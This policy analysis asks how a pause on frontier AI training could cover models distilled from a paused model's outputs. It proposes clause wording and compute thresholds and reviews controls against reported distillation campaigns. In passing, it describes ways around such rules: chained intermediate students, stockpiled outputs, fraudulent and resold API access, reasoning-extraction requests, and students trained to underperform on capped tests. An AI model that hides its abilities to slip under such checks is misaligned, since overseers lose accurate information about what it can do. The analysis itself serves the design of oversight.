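These estimates concern the computing load, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully. Developers may also have tuned some models to the tests. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume a small student model is harmless.

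The campaigns are a weaker reason to include such students in a pause, because people could still run them with small models whose weights are public. Puri also measured the compute used by ordinary AI work, including protein-structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls, and each use took more than any of the campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the ordinary work too. This is strong evidence against extending a pause by lowering its compute limit, but not against a test based on a model's descent or capability.

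### How the answer depends on the aim of the pause

Each side is right about some pauses, because a pause can aim to prevent new capabilities, the spread of existing ones, or faster AI research.

| Student | New capability | Spread of capability | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Redesign | Disputed | Counts | Counts |
| Specialist | Counts at hacking | Counts | Doesn't count, unless its field is AI research |
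| Economy model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts only if it does AI research |

#### New capability

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement states this aim directly and presents the limits on large training runs as only a first step. For a pause of this kind, the paused model's scores are the natural boundary. The successor scores higher in every subject and the specialist scores higher at hacking, so both runs count as frontier training.

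The redesign only equals the paused model, so it counts if frontier training means matching the best model but not if it means exceeding it. *Legal Considerations* suggests separating models that regulators understand from those they don't. American law already does this with chemicals by requiring manufacturers to get a license for any substance that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known ones. The redesign is similarly unfamiliar because it has a new architecture, and evaluators can't assume that it will behave as the paused model does. It is also a new starting point for further gains. For both reasons, a judge should count the redesign by default, even though its expected score is no higher than the paused model's.

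If the judge approves it anyway, the run should proceed under conditions like those in *Article IV*, under which inspectors can request intermediate versions of a model during training and can pause a single run or a whole class of runs.

#### Spread

Other supporters of pacing worry mainly about who else will reach the frontier while the leading companies slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, think the important question is how large the gap between America and China would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into those that are homegrown, such as domestic talent and data, and those derived from the United States, such as smuggled chips and distillation. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and seems relatively easy to fix. Anthropic also says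 large-scale distillation is part of the reason Chinese companies are so close behind, though it competes with them.

Under this aim, the judge should compare a student with what other people already have. The best downloadable model solves 55% of the hacking problems, so the economy model, at 50%, gives nobody a new ability. The other three students all score well above 55%. Their abilities don't spread while the developer keeps them on its own servers, but a pause on training has to apply before the weights exist, because nobody can recall them after a theft or release. The theft or release of the specialist would be the most serious, because it has 8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop.

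#### Faster AI research

According to the newsletter Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. The first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is AI's growing role in building its successors. The later essay lists speed limits on self-improvement separately from pacing the frontier, so Amodei apparently regards them as different aims.

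For this aim, the judge needs to know how much research a student can do per chip and whether anyone will use it for research. The successor counts because it is more capable than the paused model. The redesign counts because it has the same skill and handles long documents, such as large codebases, with less compute. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict research that makes AI development or use more efficient, so it could cover work on the new architecture even if that work used no teacher model. The specialist can contribute little to research while it scores 40% outside hacking, but a specialist in designing training runs would count immediately.

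The economy model can speed up research only if somebody uses it for research, so limiting that use would be enough. The developer could still train the model and sell access. With that limit in place, the economy model is the only one of the four that doesn't count under any of the three aims. This result also depends on which models are already available. If the best downloadable model solved only 20% of the hacking problems, an economy model that solved 50% would count under a pause meant to stop the spread of capability.

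## Write a pause rule that covers distillation

A drafter who knows which student models should count as frontier training still needs wording that distinguishes them from other students before anyone trains them. The seven main options range from adding up the run's compute differently to controlling what the paused model does. The table shows what each would add to the last example's ban on runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which already stops the successor.

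| Option | Economy model | Redesign | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count generation compute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Count all upstream compute | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Tenfold lower threshold for students | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| Ban outputs made after a cut-off date | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Cap students at the paused model's score | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
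| Require approval from a list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Depends on the list |
| Restrict the paused model to named tasks | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

### Count generation compute

> A run's total includes all computation that any model uses to write, rewrite, select or score the run's training data, whether or not the developer keeps the result.

With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, this wording adds almost nothing. The paused model would have to write about 125 trillion tokens before generation alone reached the limit, and the economy model's data took only 4 trillion. The wording matters only under a much lower limit, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The economy model's total of 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would exceed that.

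The rule requires some bookkeeping from developers, including those who use synthetic data from models that nobody has paused. A developer can also shrink the compute total by having a smaller model write the data. The 30-billion-parameter student needs a thirteenth of the paused model's compute per token, so a developer could train that student first and then use it as the teacher. A regulator would notice reported generation compute per token falling without a drop in students' scores.

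*Beyond Training* (2026) says existing thresholds do not cover inference. This is too broad for the EU, where a recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it is right about what a model does after training. For that later use, the paper considers thresholds useful only as a first screen.

### Count upstream compute

> A student's total includes [all / 30%] of the total of every model whose output it trains on.

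Counting all of the paused model's compute toward each student's total stops every student, even one that learned from ten answers. Counting a flat share of it stops the wrong students. The redesign reaches the limit at a share of 28%, the economy model at 40% and the specialist at 41%, because the share adds the same amount to each and the specialist has the least compute of its own. Any share that stops the specialist, the best hacker of the three, also stops the economy model, which is the worst hacker.

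If the rule counts only part of a teacher model's compute toward its student, the inherited share also shrinks with each distillation step. At a 30% share, the redesign is illegal if it is distilled directly from the paused model. If the developer first trains a small intermediate student and distills the redesign from that, the redesign inherits only 9% of the paused model's compute and is legal. The sign of this would be small models that nobody sells and that are used only to write training data.

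### Set a lower threshold for students

> Nobody may spend more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in one run or several, on training a model with the output of a paused model.

Thresholds that depend on the data or the starting model have precedents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, later revoked by President Trump, set a general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but only 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences (*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*). California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost above $10 million. International proposals seldom make such distinctions. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four give numerical thresholds for a ban, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and only one, by Scher and colleagues,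 adds a separate ban on large post-training runs.

It is uncertain how much lower the students' threshold should be. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a factor of ten, but their evidence ranges widely. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinarily trained ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. MiniMA, a student of Llama 2 7B, used a fiftieth of the compute. Those factors would put the threshold between 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The economy model and the specialist pass at either end of that range.

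The threshold would have to be below 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> to stop the specialist. At 10<sup>21</sup>, the rule would cover anyone who keeps a single H100 busy for a month, including many university groups, and it would still miss the run with 920 answers. If developers were designing their runs around the threshold, declared runs would cluster just below it.

### Set a cut-off date for outputs

> Nobody may train a model on output that a paused model produced after [date]. Output includes text, code, token probabilities, scores and grades, and anything a person or another model has rewritten from them.

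Under this wording, the rule no longer depends on the size of the run, so it covers even the 920-answer run. It also ends on-policy distillation immediately, because that method can't use saved output.

However, developers can stockpile written answers. With 100,000 chips at 10% utilization, the paused model could write the 4 trillion tokens used in the worked run in under four days. The cut-off should therefore be the day the government announces the pause, or earlier, rather than the day the law takes effect.

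Much of the burden falls on customers. A company that uses the paused model to grade its own small model's answers would have to switch to another model in the middle of a project.

A text file has no reliable date, so a developer could present new answers as old ones. One sign of this would be an "old" archive containing solutions to problems that nobody had published by the cut-off.

### Cap the student's capability

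> A developer must stop training a student of a paused model as soon as any saved version scores above the paused model on [listed tests], and may not use or release that version.

Only this option separates the specialist from the economy model by the ability that makes the specialist dangerous, but it requires accurate tests. On 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of four points, so a student exactly as good as its teacher would often appear to exceed the cap. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points.

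If a student is tested only after training, a model that fails the test already exists. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Training spreads copies over many chips, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. The sample wording therefore applies to versions saved during training as well as to the finished student.

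Developers can also game a cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could pass a perplexity limit. A student could similarly learn to do badly on the listed tests. Biden's order covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. A cap can use the same idea by having evaluators briefly fine-tune the student before testing it. A large jump in its score would suggest that the developer had hidden an ability.

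### Require approval for listed methods and purposes

> Nobody may train a model on a paused model's output unless the method and purpose are both on the regulator's list and the run has written approval before it begins.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists approved techniques and forbids the rest. It also lets the technical body refuse a run if it can't see enough of the data, and it presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. A pause rule can also shift the burden by forbidding any technique that isn't on its approved list.

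This approach would delay every applicant and require a regulator with enough technical staff to read the applications. Westover and Sheffield face the same trade-off in defining capabilities work. The simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they reject it because they want companies to have compute left for safety work and outside customers. An empty list of permitted purposes would be equally robust, and each purpose added to it gives developers another label to apply to a doubtful run.

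If every application includes a forecast of the student's scores, the regulator can compare it with the finished model's actual scores. If approved "products" regularly scored higher than forecast, that would show that the list was too loose.

### Restrict the paused model to named tasks

> During the pause, the developer may run the paused model only to serve outside customers, test it for dangers and perform [other named tasks]. The developer may not run it to write, select or score training data, or to do AI research.

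This rule stops the example run on the first day of data generation. It also stops the paused model from designing experiments or writing code for its successor, which a rule covering only training data would not do. But the developer's engineers lose their best programming assistant for much of their work, and customers can still save the answers they buy.

A subsidiary could pose as a customer, or the developer could run the model on unmonitored chips. Because of the second possibility, Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that even a delay on internal deployment needs verified reports of how a company uses its compute. Larsen and Dean propose a log that records the type, user, model, data and chip-hours of each workload. A false customer might appear in this log as an account that buys trillions of tokens but has no visible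 product.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. A drafter should therefore combine this option with a limit on training, so that each may still reveal a breach of the other.

### Choose the exemptions

A student model can learn as well from answers collected before the pause as from newer ones, so exempting all the older data would reward whoever stockpiled the most. But banning all of it would force people who collected it lawfully to delete text they may no longer be able to identify. A workable compromise is to allow the older data but limit the compute anyone may spend training each student model on it.

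The rule can treat text on the public web the same way a compute count does, exempting what a general crawl happened to collect but covering a collection of the paused model's answers.

Any exemption for small amounts needs a very low limit, since training on about 8 million tokens from DeepSeek-R1 was enough for a large gain. A limit of one million tokens, roughly 110 answers as long as those from R1, would still allow a class project. Nobody has shown that this amount is harmless, so a capability cap should still apply.

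If the paused model's weights are public, its developer can't control who runs it. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A 16-GPU cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each. At 10% utilization, the cluster could generate 8 million tokens in a little over an hour. A pause can still restrict large training runs on a public model's output, but it can't realistically prevent small ones.

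Whether a student may teach other models can depend on its ability rather than its descent from the paused model. If it scores above the best freely available model on the abilities that led to the pause, its output counts as the paused model's. In the example that line is 55%, so the economy model may teach others but the redesign may not. A weak student could still be used to reword its teacher's output, so the definition of output has to include rewritten text.

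University groups and hobbyists usually need an exemption based on size. Scher and colleagues chose their monitoring limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a week on 16 H100s, so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. The specialist's run would fit under that limit, so the size exemption also needs a capability cap.

Some safety research requires training students that a pause would otherwise forbid. Researchers have to train students on a faulty teacher to test whether they inherit the fault, or to try to distill it away. Scher and colleagues' draft allows a presumption of approval for activities such as safety evaluations. A pause rule could extend that presumption to small students that stay in a sealed environment and are never deployed. A repaired student as capable as the paused model should need individual approval, because nobody could verify its deletion if the repair failed.

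### Lower the thresholds as methods improve

A fixed threshold permits more capable models each year, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor g each year, then a threshold that keeps the same ability out of reach after t years is

F(t) = F(0) / g<sup>t</sup>

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate of 2 to 6 for g, while Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60. The choice of g makes a very large difference when starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

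| Yearly factor | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years | Years until it reaches 10<sup>22</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.1 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.2 |

A forbidden run at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would fit on a cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Barnett expects that governing AI by limiting compute will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research too.

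Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" also includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous system, or that somebody could modify into one. Barnett's plan lets people run existing models freely because it assumes that none of them meets this definition. That assumption is false if the pause begins because the best model is already dangerous. Models trained on its outputs may then be dangerous from the first day, even at a tiny fraction of the threshold, and no yearly reduction in the threshold would catch up with them. This is the strongest reason to restrict the paused model's outputs as well as the size of training runs.

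The published rates may overstate how fast a threshold has to fall during a pause. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large-scale training. In the extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability would eventually stagnate under a fixed limit. But the paper also suggests that developers under a long-term limit might find better methods for small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Distillation is one such method. A cautious drafter could start with a factor of three and adjust it by testing the best models trained just below the threshold.

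The law should also specify who makes the adjustment. *Legal Considerations* notes that agencies can update a definition faster than a legislature can, but a statute is harder to overturn in court. It adds that many laws pair a broad statutory definition with a detailed regulatory one. SB 1047 would have let an agency reset its compute thresholds from 2027 but fixed the $100 million cost requirement in the statute, so falling prices could have removed large models from the bill's scope. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU lets the Commission change its threshold but has no automatic formula. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. A pause statute could set a yearly reduction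 and let an agency speed it up or slow it down.

### A model clause

The clause below combines the cut-off date, the restriction on internal use, a low threshold for older data, an approval requirement and a capability cap. Developers report generation and upstream compute, but the clause doesn't limit either because a list of paused models identifies the teachers more directly. The values in brackets fit the example.

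1. The regulator lists each paused model. A listing covers every copy and saved version, and every model that starts from its weights.
2. "Output" means text, code, token probabilities, scores, grades and selections of data, including anything that a person or a model has rewritten from them.
3. The developer may run a listed model only to serve outside customers, to test it and to perform other tasks that the regulator names. The developer may not run it to produce training data or to carry out AI research.
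4. Nobody may train a model on output that a listed model produced after [the day the government announced the pause].
5. Nobody may spend more than [10<sup>22</sup>] FLOP, over all runs together, on training a model with older output. This limit falls by a factor of [three] each year unless the regulator sets another rate.
6. The regulator may approve an exception to paragraphs 3 to 5 before a run begins. The developer must state the method, purpose, expected scores and compute, and must test the student for the fault that led to the pause.
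7. A developer must stop training any student that scores above [80%] on the listed tests, after brief fine-tuning and with many attempts at each problem. If a student scores above [55%], its output counts as the output of a listed model.
8. Paragraphs 4 and 5 do not apply to text that a general web crawl collected, or to a student that learns from fewer than [one million] tokens that listed models wrote or scored.

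The clause also needs to define FLOP. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by using lower-precision numbers.

In the worked run, the developer breaks paragraph 3 on the first of the 37 days the paused model takes to generate the data. Buying the same text from a customer would break paragraph 4. If the trillion tokens already existed when the government announced the pause, training on all of them would take 18 times the limit in paragraph 5, so the developer could use only about 56 billion. These results would be the same if the developer started from the older 30-billion-parameter model.

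The developer can still apply for approval. The student is forecast to score 50% on the hacking test, below the 55% scored by a model that anyone can download. The regulator could therefore reasonably approve the student for serving customers, provided that nobody uses it for AI research and it passes the tests for the fault.

The clause would not stop every dangerous student. The specialist's run takes 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, so only the cap would apply if its developer had stored the paused model's solutions in advance. The student could then still reach 80% at hacking. A government mainly worried about that ability spreading would have to lower the cap to 55%. The cap also misses any ability the tests leave out, and evaluators may allow a student fewer attempts than an attacker would make. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request can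 make up for about 100 times less training.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 also depend on knowing where training data came from. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check whether anyone has used distillation to bypass a threshold. Even perfect records of training data would not show what people had learned from the paused model. An engineer at another company could, like any customer, ask it for a better training method and then apply that method without training on the answer.

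## Limit what outsiders can take from a paused model

The model clause forbids anyone to train on a paused model's new output, but a government can enforce it only against people and companies within its reach. A foreign competitor can still obtain the model's answers, directly or through a reseller, and train on them while the model's developer waits. To hinder this, the developer has to control who uses the paused model and what they get back. These controls reduce revenue and inconvenience ordinary customers, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much competitors gain from copied answers.

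### What Anthropic and the US agencies found

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies mainly wanted Claude's distinctive skills, such as reasoning, programming and using tools over many steps. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies using network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

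Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies that assumption to each company and compares the results with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites that estimate.

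| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |

If the three companies divided the tokens equally, each would have 8 to 21 times as many as R1's dataset, so CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that the divided tokens would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than R1's dataset. But Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, so the companies may have collected much more from American models as a whole.

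In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

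The advisory is less reliable about which models DeepSeek used to train which of its own. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only to train later versions.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique.

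### How much the copying matters

The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, not from measuring what the student models gained. In November, two committees of the House of Representatives reached a similar conclusion in a joint report, which finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

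CNAS argues that the companies compete in a harsh market, where spending so much effort on copying would be a serious strategic error if it didn't help them. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe their industry as reliant on shortcuts, and notes that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data. This is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but weaker evidence that they depend on it, since a company would also copy answers to save a modest amount of money.

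Lambert considers the volume large enough to improve a model's post-training but doubts that it was crucial. His main reason is that the best models now need reinforcement learning at scale. Most of the compute for that goes into the student's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. A developer also has to work out how to use a teacher's answers, which sometimes make the student worse. Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

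Beren Millidge, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, thinks Chinese companies would not slow down much if they lost access to American models. In his view, distilled data mainly gives a model enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to build on. Developers can do without it if they use more compute, as DeepSeek showed when it trained a reasoning model from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. They could also pay Chinese experts to write solutions, though that is slower and more expensive than asking a model. Millidge thinks the real bottlenecks are building varied practice tasks and grading the attempts reliably.

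But a teacher can help with those bottlenecks too. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and that copiers may also use a model to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Lambert thinks DeepSeek is very unlikely to have used Claude's grades during a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. Even so, losing the teacher could slow a competitor's reinforcement learning as well as its fine-tuning. The initial skill may also be worth more than Millidge allows, because R1's distilled student far outscored the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

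Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She says other factors matter at least as much, including the companies' own innovations and their possible theft of algorithms and data.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to quantifying the saving, suggesting that distillation may reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation accounts for at most that sixfold reduction, because it was only part of the model's training. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill. Epoch AI doubts that distillation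 can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

Nobody outside these companies can settle the matter by experiment. CNAS points out that an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. That would require the company's private model and datasets, and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimate of a several-fold saving is weakly supported, but better supported than the claims that copying is the core of the companies' progress or that it hardly matters.

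### What competitors can gain during a pause

A several-fold saving matters more during a pause than in an ordinary race, because the leader has stopped moving. As a rough illustration,

time to catch up ≈ t × k / s

where t is how long the paused model took to train, k is how many times more compute its developer had than the competitor, and s is the factor by which distillation reduces the compute needed. If the paused model took three months to train and its developer had ten times as much compute, a competitor without distillation would need 30 months. A fourfold saving would reduce this to seven and a half. Access controls that halved the saving would raise it to 15. The formula ignores experiments, borrowed algorithms and whatever the competitor has already trained, so it is no forecast, but it shows how much time good controls might buy.

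Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They expect catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. A pause therefore keeps competitors from getting better models to distill. MiniMax redirected its distillation campaign to the newest Claude model overnight, which suggests that it put a high value on having a better model to distill. During a pause, it would have had no newer model to switch to.

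This argument is strongest if the agencies are right about how much Chinese companies depend on copying. Yet in the same month as the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, arguing that China wouldn't pause (Center for American Progress, 2026). If copying American models is the core of Chinese strategy, an American pause would slow China too, even if China didn't agree to one. If Millidge is right instead, the United States would lose more of its lead by pausing, and tighter access controls would do little to protect that lead.

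Training on a paused model's outputs may not be enough for a competitor to surpass it. Of the methods Epoch AI considers, only a company's own innovations could let it overtake the leader, while distillation mainly helps it catch up. But catching up makes overtaking easier. Lambert notes that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. In earlier experiments, student models also surpassed their teachers after checking their own attempts. A competitor that has not paused can add reinforcement learning once copying stops helping.

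Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, fears something similar even without a pause. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his concern that competitors could stay six to 12 months behind at 5% to 10% of the cost, then invest heavily and take the lead when the American market falters. A long pause would give them that opening. The government that declares one therefore needs to track how much compute competitors are adding, as well as how many answers they are collecting from the paused model.

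### Controls on access and their costs

#### Identity checks and regional limits

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts under false names. In February Anthropic said it had tightened them for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that copiers most often exploited. The main weakness is that access can be resold. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks replace accounts as fast as developers ban them. CNAS found a reseller that lists bans as an ordinary operating expense.

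Checks by the developer also miss customers who reach the model through a cloud company or a service that routes requests among several models. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs or outputs with the companies whose models it offers. Developers and cloud companies could compare warning signs without revealing the text of requests, but according to CNAS, uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law has slowed this. A pause statute could remove that uncertainty by stating which signs they may share.

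Regional limits only stop customers who don't hide their location. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers route requests through other countries. Blocking those routes would also block legitimate businesses that use the same networks. Location is also a poor way to decide whom to block during a pause, because a competitor in a friendly country may not have paused either.

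#### Hidden reasoning

Most developers hide a model's full reasoning or show only a summary, because the reasoning is what copiers most want. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic test in which a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The report does not give the student's score before training, so the summaries may still have taught it a great deal. A copier can also have another model write new reasoning to fit the answers. For Fable 5, this produced better students than the original reasoning did.

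Users sometimes try to extract the hidden reasoning, so Anthropic added further defenses in 2026. New API accounts can no longer edit the record of what Claude has already said, and a classifier blocks requests that appear designed to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that copiers are collecting about 90% to 99% less data.

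A 99% reduction would still leave enough to teach a narrow skill. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. One percent of that is 1 billion tokens, more than 100 times the 8 million tokens of R1's answers that produced a large gain in mathematics.

The drawbacks are easier to see than the benefits. According to 许, some developers had to update their software, and Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of business. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but a service that receives 100 million legitimate requests a day could block up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, including those it blocks by mistake. Hiding the model's reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see why an answer is wrong.

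#### Altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers who suspect copying to alter their model's answers subtly, so that a student model learns less from them. Copiers already look for altered answers, and the advisory describes how they check the quality of what they collect. In programming and mathematics, they can also run automatic checks and discard wrong answers. Alteration therefore works best on subjects where answers are hard to check, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying is also least likely to notice a bad answer on those subjects. For a model that hospitals or banks use, an open refusal is safer because the customer knows to look elsewhere.

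In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate customers. If these safeguards work, they would suit a pause well, because the developer could apply them to every answer without having to decide which customers to suspect.

#### Narrower access and withdrawal

The developer can restrict sales of a paused model to its own applications or to customers it has investigated. Interconnects describes the first option as possible but predicts that no leading company will soon risk giving up its API, because customers expect one and competitors would offer theirs. A pause rule that restricted every paused model in the same way would weaken this objection, at least among the companies it covered.

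Even tight restrictions may not work for long. The House Homeland Security Committee describes how an American developer judged Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete software exploits comparably well. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had distilled hacking skills from leading American models. Since the public couldn't use Mythos Preview, Zhipu probably learned from other models, its own research or both. To keep others from copying the paused model's most dangerous skill, a government may therefore also have to restrict access to somewhat weaker models that have it.

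Withdrawing the paused model from service stops all new copying by outsiders, and the developer doesn't have to tell copiers from customers. But competitors keep the answers they have saved and can still learn from models that remain on sale. The developer loses the income, and everyone who relied on the model has to replace it. Withdrawal also rules out the simplest halt that Lifland and colleagues propose, in which companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers.

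The right level of control depends on the aim of the pause. If the government wants to stop a dangerous skill from spreading, the developer can refuse requests in that subject, or answer them only for vetted customers, and keep serving everyone else. If the aim is to prevent new capabilities, the government may allow ordinary service with the model's reasoning hidden, since outsiders who train on the model's answers will mostly approach its level rather than pass it. But if competitors are already close to that level, a little more copying may be enough for their own reinforcement learning to take them further.

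### American measures against foreign distillation

A memorandum issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 23 April 2026 directs federal departments to share intelligence with American developers about foreign campaigns to copy their models, help developers strengthen their defenses, and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. The Next Web (2026) describes the memorandum as a policy statement rather than a binding rule, and it announced no sanctions.

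In July Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser and the memorandum's author, drew a line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him as calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemning large-scale, covert copying of American technology. The administration also accused Moonshot of copying Fable. It had not put Chinese model developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, over these accusations by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. (Zhipu was already on the list.)

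Congress has considered a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). According to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require the secretary of state to identify and publicly name foreign entities that extract the capabilities of closed American models. Those entities could then face export restrictions and sanctions that block their property.

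The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

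H.R. 8283 would fit a pause poorly even if Congress passed it. Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* (2026) estimates that the first names could become public within 210 days of enactment, by which time a short pause would be over. The text introduced in Congress treats training that follows the model owner's terms as legitimate, so a developer could pause its own training and license the paused model's outputs to a competitor without triggering the bill. The bill also doesn't cover domestic competitors or models with public weights.

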